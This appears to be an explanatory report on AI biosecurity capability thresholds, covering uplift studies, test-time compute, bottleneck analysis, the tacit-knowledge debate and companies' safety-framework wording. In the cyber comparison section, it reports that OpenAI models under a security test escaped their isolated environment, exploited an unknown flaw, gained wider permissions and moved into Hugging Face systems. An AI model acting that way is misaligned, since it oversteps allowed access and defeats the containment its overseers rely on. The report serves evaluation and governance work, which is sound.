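# Biology and other expert skills as AI safety thresholds, and whether test-time compute can close capability gaps

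## Thresholds, uplift and test-time compute: the background

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government requires stronger safeguards on a model. The leading example is help with biological weapons. Applying a threshold requires testing the model. If the model fails a test of dangerous biological skill, a safety team at the company or an evaluator at a government institute must then judge whether it would also fail with a hundred times the compute, meaning the chips and processing time it uses.

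Test-time compute matters here because a test measures a model at only one level of it. A model that has a skill but runs out of compute halfway through the task scores zero, just like a model that lacks the skill. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare testing a model with a small, fixed amount of compute to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A customer with money, or a thief with a stolen copy of the model and access to chips, has no reason to stay within the tester's compute limit.

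### What a threshold is for

Developers write their thresholds into documents called frontier safety frameworks. These consist largely of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a given level, the company takes specified measures, such as filtering questions and answers or restricting who may use the model. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A company has to write down the level before it tests the model. Otherwise it decides what counts as dangerous just before a launch, when a bad result would hurt it most.

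A framework could tie safeguards to something other than ability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares four options. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. Risk is what ultimately matters, but estimates of it are too uncertain to rely on. An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with the model's help, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. A compute threshold limits the processing power used in training, which developers can measure easily but which is an imperfect guide to risk. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, which is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to it than training compute is. The Forum found that capability thresholds had become the most common type for biology.

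Training compute had advantages as a proxy, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists: regulators can quantify it, detect it and deny people access to it, and few companies make the chips. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26.

However, a user can add compute after training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below both lines. Run with 10,000 times the usual compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute. By that rule, a 10,000-fold increase is equivalent to about 630 times the training compute, and a hundredfold increase to about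 25 times. Ord warns against relying on the formula, since the benefit varies a great deal from task to task and many techniques plateau however much compute is added.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the small model gains ability without needing as much training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, describes an emerging position in the literature that training-compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter but are not sufficient on their own.

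### Uplift

Most biological thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet. Researchers measure it by comparing how people with and without the model do on the same task.

Uplift and a model's own score can come apart. Take an invented task, freeing the jammed shutter of an old film camera, at which 20 of 100 untrained people succeed with the internet alone:

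- Model A scores 90% on a written repair exam, and 24 of 100 people succeed with its help: an uplift of 4 percentage points.
- Model B scores 60% on the same exam, and 45 of 100 people succeed with its help: an uplift of 25 points.

Model A's answers may be correct but useless to someone who cannot tell which spring they refer to. The baseline also matters, because even a perfect model adds little if a good repair video is already online.

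The published evidence on biology has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet the earlier uplift studies they review found little or no effect, and the results were generally not statistically significant. Those studies were small, tested models that are now old, and may not have had representative participants. A later Anthropic study found substantial uplift on proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon. Laws and treaties limit what researchers may try in such studies, so they often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

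Answering the hundredfold question therefore requires finding out whether extra compute raises the model's own score and whether a higher score makes a novice more successful.

### Tokens, budgets and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it uses more computation as it processes more tokens. Test-time compute, which many papers call inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, and a token budget is the limit on the tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. Definitions vary, and a budget that counts only the final answer is not comparable to one that also counts reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and the model's intermediate reasoning.

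Longer runs became a routine way to raise scores in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and o1 learned to correct mistakes and drop approaches that were not working. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%, with one attempt at each problem. Accuracy also rose smoothly with test-time compute, but OpenAI plotted the compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying it repeatedly.

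Token budgets are now much larger. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment, which used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of their comparisons come close to testing a hundredfold increase. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, they raised the budget 78-fold, from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation. On the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they raised it 625-fold, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by 0.3 points.

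We can therefore conclude very little from the size of the multiplier without knowing the task. None of the seven benchmarks in the study was a dedicated biology test, so we can't infer a result for biology from these figures.

Performance at both very large and small test-time compute budgets matters for safety, because it indicates what a well-funded group could get from a model and what almost anyone could.

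### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with a limit of a million tokens can give the model one attempt of a million tokens or twenty attempts of 50,000. Researchers call the first approach serial scaling and the second parallel scaling. In one long attempt, the model can build on its earlier work, detect errors and change course. In many short attempts, it starts afresh each time, and a person or a program has to pick the best answer.

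OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave examples of parallel test-time compute. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

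Both gains depended on having a way to find the good answers. When OpenAI simulated choosing the 50 submissions at random, the score fell to 156. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's own grader identified the good ones. A person working in a laboratory has no such grader and has to test answers through slow, expensive experiments.

The announcement also reports that on the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 69.2% with one attempt and 68.4% by majority vote among 64 attempts. The difference is too small to mean anything, but voting did not raise the score. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and it cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

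The type of task matters as well. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks in a computer environment that keeps the results of the model's earlier actions.

### Scaffolds and elicitation

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, which help it use a large compute budget. On tasks that needed a computer, the scaffold in the AISI study let the model run commands and write programs. Once the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier parts. Without this step, a run would have ended when the model's context window filled up, and scores would have stopped rising for a reason largely unrelated to skill. The study deliberately used simple methods and presents its results as a lower bound on the performance such methods can elicit.

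Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and compute. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and so can refusals. For example, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but declines fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Scored on their most frequent answer from 32 attempts, Astra got 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%.

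The two products have identical weights, but their scores differ by 15 points. To estimate the ability that refusals might hide, OpenAI also counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer. That gave a score of 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of its "High" capability level. An evaluator who saw only Astra's 63.3% and responded by increasing the token budget would not have addressed the cause of the lower score.

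### Why biology is the usual case

A contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, so a small group could in principle do harm on a scale that would otherwise take an army. One obstacle for such groups is a lack of expertise, which language models can supply. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Experts still disagree about how much these models add to the danger, since a novice would also need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures by hand.

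Frameworks usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Evaluators have given chemical risk less attention than biological risk.

Cyberattacks are a separate domain and easier to test, because the whole task takes place on a computer and an evaluator can see at once whether an attack has worked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models at apprentice level in 2023 (tasks for someone with under a year of experience) and records the first completed expert-level tasks in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Cyber tests also provide some of the clearest evidence on the effect of longer runs. In the AISI study, all ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

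### The order of the task

Judging a model against a threshold takes six steps, and the order saves both money and mistakes.

1. Choose the skills. A weapons project fails at particular points, and a model's ability matters most there.
2. State the threshold before any results come in: who receives the help, for what task, how much of it, and compared with which other tools.
3. Test the model alone, which is fairly cheap, and then people who use it, which is slow and expensive.
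4. Diagnose the gap if the model falls short. The needed facts may be missing both from the model and from anything it can consult (an information-limited gap), or the model may have had them and done too little work with them (a compute-limited gap). Refusals and a poor scaffold need ruling out here as well.
5. Vary the compute and plot the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit.
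6. Decide whether the model crosses the threshold, and allow for the possibility that the evidence cannot settle it.

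## Which expert skills matter most for misuse

Biologists do thousands of tasks that a language model might help with, and no safety team can test them all. Evaluators choose among them by starting with the harmful project and looking for the stage where most people would fail. A skill matters for a threshold if it helps someone get past that stage.

### Finding the bottleneck

The method has four steps:

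1. Name the outcome and the kind of person attempting it.
2. Divide the project into a few broad stages.
3. For each stage, estimate what share of the people who reach it would get through with the tools they already have.
4. Find out why the others fail, and ask whether a model could supply what they lack.

The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of this kind bottleneck assessments. For biology, it lists generating and assessing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating a weapon, and releasing it. It also lists autonomous biological research, which could speed up several of these stages.

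Take an invented project, casting a bronze bell that rings in tune. An amateur has to get through four stages, with made-up chances of success:

| Stage | Chance of getting through | Overall chance if a model made this stage certain |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up a design | 0.8 | 1.25% |
| Get the metal and a furnace | 0.5 | 2% |
| Cast the bell without a flaw | 0.05 | 20% |
| Tune it | 0.5 | 2% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.01, so 1% of amateurs end up with a good bell. A model that answers every design question perfectly raises this to only 1.25%. If a model that is worse at design questions but can explain a crack from a photograph of the casting raises the chance at the third stage from 0.05 to 0.25, the overall chance rises to 5%. Without improving the casting, a model would have to make success at the other three stages certain to reach 5%.

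In general, raising the chance of passing one stage raises the overall chance of success by the same factor. Improving a stage that 80% of people already pass can multiply the overall chance by at most 1.25, while improving one that 5% pass can multiply it by up to 20.

The table allows only one try at each stage, but real projects may allow several. An amateur who makes five castings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 23% chance of at least one good bell. In practice the tries are not independent, since someone who doesn't know why the first bell cracked will probably crack the second in the same way. Advice can therefore be worth more after a failure than before it. Also, if a model makes the first stage easy, less able people reach the third stage, and more of them may fail there.

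The bottleneck also depends on who is trying. A professional bell founder gains little from a model that explains why bells crack. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares an actor's money, skills and equipment to rungs on a ladder. A gate marks the height at which the harm becomes feasible. Experts and states start with many rungs in place, and an evaluator has to determine which missing rungs a model adds for a particular actor.

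Nobody has reliable numbers for a real weapons project, because few groups have tried one and they worked in secret. Going through the stages of a project can still correct a first impression of how hard it would be. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes asking one Soviet veteran whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He thought it would be easy, so she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he named more knowledge, equipment or people the group would need, and by the end he no longer thought it simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

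### Recall, planning, troubleshooting and technique

Factual recall helps mainly at the start of a project, where people rarely get stuck. Much of the information is already public, although Bengio and colleagues note that a model lets novices find it and put it in context faster than a search engine does. A high score on a recall test is therefore weak evidence of danger. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, judged that the questions in WMDP, a common test of hazardous knowledge, often resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work. They also looked for published biological-risk tests from eight AI companies and found none from four.

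Planning means using facts to decide the order of work, what has to be ready before each step, how much time and money to set aside, and what to do if something is unavailable. Models can help a good deal with this. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a procedure, and someone still has to carry it out.

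Troubleshooting means working out why a procedure failed and what to change, so it can turn repeated failures into progress. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) singles it out because carrying out the technical work is often the main barrier to building a weapon. The report also found that leading models were better than human experts at detecting errors in biological protocols.

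The evidence from such tests is weaker than it looks. Ho and Berg point out that ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, uses published protocols with errors added, and a real attacker could look up the correct version. They give more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems whose answers should not be on the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. But the test questions already describe the problem, while a novice would have to notice and report the relevant details, and might not know which ones matter.

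Hands-on technique is the skill a text model is least able to supply. In Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with scientists, the main example is pipetting, the routine task of moving small amounts of liquid. A protocol may specify gentle pipetting, but the right pressure depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. A model with a camera feed could coach someone through the motions, but the person would still need practice. Laboratory robots could eventually take over some of this work.

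### Design tools and long projects

Computational design means using software to propose new molecules, proteins or genetic sequences, or to improve existing ones. Much of this work relies on biological design tools, specialised models trained mainly on biological data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes lowering barriers to entry, which gives more people access to existing capabilities, from raising the ceiling of harm, which lets skilled people do something new. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls a similar pair of risks diffusion and amplification. Language models mostly lower barriers to entry, while Ho and Berg suggest that design tools may have more effect on the worst possible harms.

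Under the bottleneck method, the distinction matters because different skills can limit novices and experts. A novice who cannot carry out a known procedure gains almost nothing from a better design, and a new design may be harder to build because nobody has published instructions for it. An expert laboratory that can build almost anything it designs may be limited by design instead.

Designs also fail often. Musheno describes a 2026 study in which researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The result is scientifically important, but it took expert researchers, specially adapted models and much laboratory screening.

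Until recently, the tools were also hard to use. A user had to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. AI agents, which are models that use software and carry out several steps by themselves, can now do some of this work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents at RAND, a US research institute, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They found that the agents could manage initial interactions with the tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The researchers did not show that the agents could produce a dangerous design, and they recommended targeted tests of that ability.

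Restricting access to the tools would be difficult. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools were judged to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Evaluators should therefore test a language model together with the tools a user could connect to it, because testing the model alone would miss what the combination can do.

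Running a long project means coordinating many stages over months, remembering earlier decisions and changing the plan when something fails. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger is a single system that can do this by combining knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. Testing each skill separately can miss this danger, because two stages that work on their own may not work together.

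Current AI systems do some of these parts well. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that agents consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures done at a computer. Their results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity, and SecureBio concluded that the agents could not yet automate the whole process.

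### How biology compares with other domains

The same skill can be worth a lot in one field and very little in another. The entries below are rough rankings, not measurements.

| Domain | Possible scale of harm | Dependence on materials | Dependence on expertise | Already available without AI | Time to check an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Very large if an agent spreads | Moderate; much equipment has ordinary uses | High, and often specific to one organism | Published science, but less practical know-how | Days to months |
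| Chemistry | Large but usually local | High for the most dangerous agents | Moderate to high | Published chemistry | Hours to days |
| Nuclear | Very large | Decisive | High | General physics and engineering | Months to years |
| Radiological | Local, mainly contamination | Decisive | Lower than for a nuclear weapon | General safety and physics information | Varies |
| Cyber | From one organisation to many at once | Very low | High for difficult targets | Public tools, code and training | Seconds to hours |

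Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a bottleneck that advice cannot remove, because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A model can explain enrichment but cannot supply the material. Expertise is a second barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research from the 1990s estimating that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist. Musheno's article therefore treats AI mainly as a possible help to states that already have scientists, factories and a civilian nuclear industry.

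A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes less expertise than building a nuclear weapon, but the attacker still needs the material. A single score for all CBRN weapons would hide how little better answers from an AI model help an attacker who lacks the physical materials.

Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so their effects are usually more local than those of a contagious disease. Laws also control many of the materials. Chemists can often analyse a product the same day, while biologists may have to wait for something to grow, so a model's troubleshooting advice is easier to test in chemistry.

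Experts disagree about how much materials matter in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the focus on materials comes from nuclear policy and fits biology badly, because much of the equipment has legitimate uses and is on sale. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They add that quite a few people already have access to one. The need for a laboratory may therefore stop an isolated novice but not an insider.

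A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They found a previously unknown software flaw, gained wider permissions and moved from one system to another. A language model has no comparable way to complete the physical stages of biological work by itself.

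In cyber, an agent can check and retry an attack within seconds, so a larger token budget gives it more attempts. A larger budget does not make laboratory results arrive any sooner. Evaluators should therefore be careful about predicting the effect of longer runs in biology from their effect in cyber.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biology expertise is the most contested entry in the table. Everyone agrees that novices lack it, but people disagree about how much of it is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill learned by doing that written instructions do not fully convey.

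The case for a strong barrier rests on the history of weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon designed in Russia. Its staff could not produce the weapon until some of the original scientists came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took years of further experiments, and production took five years. In her podcast interview, she adds that leading Soviet virologists at another institute, Vector, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American veterans told her it took them about two decades.

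She also argues that no individual holds all the necessary knowledge. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A secret group struggles to develop either kind because it has to limit who talks to whom.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University also stresses the role of tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she considers AI-enabled biological weapons a possible but distant concern. Her main subject is how intelligence analysts could use AI, and she warns that systems working with codified data cannot assess the tacit parts of weapons work.

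Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments take false comfort from this history. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, and break it down into smaller abilities that a model might be able to describe. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of the paper, their main case is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, but he taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. His notes show him choosing between methods and dealing with unexpected problems, which takes the kind of practical judgement that written instructions supposedly leave out. Brent and McKelvey say his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures used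 with animal viruses.

Researchers questioned three models from 2024 about a sensitive virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly expects models to substitute for some knowledge that people used to acquire over decades.

In her article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to this kind of argument, though not to Brent and McKelvey by name. She thinks the definition is too narrow. Scientists can put some tips into words, but they do other things without knowing that they matter, and a newcomer learns those only by working beside them. A model's instructions can't convey them, and a novice can't tell when the instructions are wrong. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), she also argues that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve.

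The Breivik case is also weaker evidence for biology than it first appears, because it is one success and we don't know how many similar attempts failed. Contamination is less of a problem in chemistry than in biology. Olvera notes that a tiny impurity is usually harmless in a chemical reaction, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture.

Brent and McKelvey's side has a good answer to the Soviet cases. The plant in Kazakhstan received documents, which could not respond to questions. A model can generate follow-up questions, possible causes and revised advice, which is part of what the visiting scientists provided. State programmes also had to produce weapons on an industrial scale, so a smaller project may need less time than they did. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, objected that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for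 most of the tasks she describes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models often reached expert level in its tests, and suggests that models may be weakening the barrier Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. But its participants worked at computers, and laboratory tests have so far given this idea less support. Musheno cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task.

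Part of the dispute arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, meaning facts that outsiders could learn only by contacting a paper's authors or other people in the field. All the models tested beat the 63% scored by a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Someone had already put every answer into words, so the test is weak evidence of manual skill. Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss manual skill, but point out that virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and that high scores should still worry anyone who thinks the unwritten facts matter.

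The two sides also differ in scope. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the whole path from choosing an agent to using a weapon, while Brent and McKelvey asked the models about one procedure along it. A novice could get excellent help from a model with that procedure and still be far from having a weapon.

An evaluator can choose which skills to test without settling the dispute, because both sides think people fail mainly at carrying out the work and correcting it, and less at finding facts. Written tests should therefore put troubleshooting first, then planning and running a long project, and factual recall last. Computational design matters more when the concern is a state or an expert laboratory. A low troubleshooting score is reassuring on either view. A high score would convince Brent and McKelvey that the barrier is falling, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would want to see what people can do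 at the bench.

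## Writing a threshold that can be tested

Developers usually write that a model needs stronger safeguards once it gives "significant" or "meaningful" help towards a weapon. Two careful teams could test the same model by that standard and reach opposite conclusions. One might give participants a weekend and count good written plans, while the other gives them two months and counts finished products. A threshold is testable if it specifies details such as the time allowed and the result to be measured before the trial starts.

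### Six choices

A threshold for uplift has to state the actor, the comparison condition, the task, the size of effect, the time allowed and the compute allowed. The bronze bell from the previous section can show what each one does. A vague threshold would read:

> The model gives amateurs significant help with making bells.

A testable version is longer:

> Adults who have taken one evening class in metalwork and have never cast a bell get eight weeks, metal and a furnace. One group can use the internet but no language model. The other can use the internet and the model being tested, with up to 20 million tokens per person. The model crosses the threshold if the share of people who cast a bell without a flaw is at least 15 percentage points higher in the group with the model.

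| Element | Choice made here | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One evening class, no casting experience | Professional founders would mostly succeed anyway, so the trial would show little uplift |
| Comparison | Internet, no language model | If the comparison group had last year's model, both groups might do equally well, and far better than amateurs once could |
| Task | A finished bell without a flaw | A written plan would miss everything that goes wrong at the furnace |
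| Size of effect | 15 percentage points | At 2 points, nearly any useful model would cross, and the trial would need thousands of people to detect it |
| Time | Eight weeks | In a weekend nobody in either group would finish, and the measured uplift would be zero |
| Compute | 20 million tokens per person | With 200,000, the help might run out before the first casting cracked |

Compute is the easiest of the six to forget. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says researchers should fix the test conditions in advance, including compute, the scaffold and the participants' training in using the model, and vary them where possible. The compute budget should reflect what the actor described in the threshold could afford.

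The comparison condition is the hardest to settle. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing the model with either what the public can use today or the resources of a fixed year. Suppose amateurs succeed 5% of the time with the internet alone, and three successive models raise that rate to 13%, 21% and 29%. Each model adds 8 points over the previous baseline, which is under the 15-point limit, but the second model is already 16 points above the internet alone. Using a fixed year prevents this drift, but the Forum warns that it may become too inflexible as the world changes. That year's resources are also hard to recreate, because ordinary search engines now include answers from language models.

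### Novices and known threats, experts and new ones

In May 2025 the Forum compared the biological thresholds of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six thresholds were slight variations of one idea, which the Forum calls non-expert uplift. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

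Non-expert uplift falls between two of the Forum's four types of threshold, capability and outcome, because it ties what a model can do to a particular harm. Companies also had a practical reason to start with novices, who lack the expertise that a model can supply. Far more people have a basic science education than have worked on weapons, so even a small rise in each person's chance of success could add up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger behind the company's 2025 novice threshold as large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model.

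Since a novice would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Forum recommends using this threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

Several companies have a second threshold for models that help experts make something new, a risk the Forum calls raising the ceiling of harm. Companies rank the two thresholds differently. In the wording the Forum collected, OpenAI put helping novices make known threats at "High" and helping experts make highly dangerous new ones one level up, at "Critical". Microsoft put both at "Critical", so the word may refer to quite different abilities in two companies' reports.

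Names and scope also change between versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called its two levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. The company now calls them CB-1, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. They no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons.

### What the current wording leaves open

The table below breaks the companies' sentences into the six elements. The Anthropic rows come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI rows come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its thresholds on this version. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework. However, it still used both levels when it released GPT-Rosalind-6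 at the end of October.

The table gives Google DeepMind's wording from version 2.0, dated February 2025. The current wording may be more specific, because Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions that September and the company published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026.

| Threshold | Actor | Comparison | Task | Size of effect | Time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
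| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Open | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | "Significantly help" | Open | Open |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Take a new weapon from design to deployment, with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a specialist of whom the world has perhaps hundreds | Open | Open |
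| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help that "enables" | Open | Open |
| OpenAI Critical, with a person | An expert | Open | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | "Enable" | Open | Open |
| OpenAI Critical, without a person | The model, connected to tools and equipment | Not needed | Complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat | Full completion | Open | Open |
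| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | A "low-resourced actor" | Open | Cause a mass-casualty event with help on scientific protocols | "Substantial increase" in ability | Open | Open |

No threshold in the table sets a time limit or a compute budget. If a model does better on longer runs, two teams could both follow the company's rules and reach opposite results, one finding the threshold not crossed at one million tokens and the other finding it crossed at a hundred million.

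Anthropic's novice threshold used to be more specific. In the wording the Forum quoted in 2025, CBRN-3 compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. The newer version, CB-1, specifies neither the 2023 baseline nor the time limit. An evaluator who wants to compare results across versions should keep using the older conditions and report them.

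Almost all thresholds are vague about the size of the effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that could be anywhere from a hundred people to a million. OpenAI partly addresses this with indicative cut-offs on particular tests, such as the 80% mark on the knowledge test described earlier, but these apply to the model's own scores and don't measure uplift.

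CB-2 is the most specific of the expert thresholds, mainly because of its footnotes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the version before May 2026 was about helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. The wording could still affect whether a model crosses the threshold. CBRN-4, the 2025 version of this level, explicitly included "substantially accelerating existing processes". If a model let an expert team finish in one year instead of three, but the team still needed its leading specialist, the model would seem to cross the 2025 threshold but might not cross CB-2.

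Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold requires. The company admits that a drawback of this approach is that people differ widely about what counts as a good assessment.

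This is a fair objection to naming a particular benchmark in a policy, since models may reach the top of it within months, but a weaker one to naming the six elements, because evaluators can improve the test without changing the question those elements define. For example, a company can replace every exam it uses and still keep the wording "people with one college course, compared with the internet alone".

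### Turning a sentence into a test

The most detailed published method for applying a threshold comes from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Several of them work at Amazon, whose own threshold covers "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives a non-specialist "material uplift" and lets that person "reliably" produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The method has a separate criterion for each part of that sentence:

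- Non-specialist: in biology, someone who has passed at least one college course in a field such as microbiology but has not completed a degree in the life sciences.
- Weapon: a scenario aimed at 100 or more casualties or, for nuclear, at acquiring and moving material.
- Expert-level: specialists rate at least 10% of the model's sampled help as equal to an expert's or better.
- Interactive instruction: in more than 70% of cases, a keyword search finds at least one technical instruction from the model.
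- Reliably: specialists' average estimate of the chance of success exceeds a figure based on past real attempts.
- Material uplift: plans made with the model are better than plans made with the internet, by the statistical test described below.

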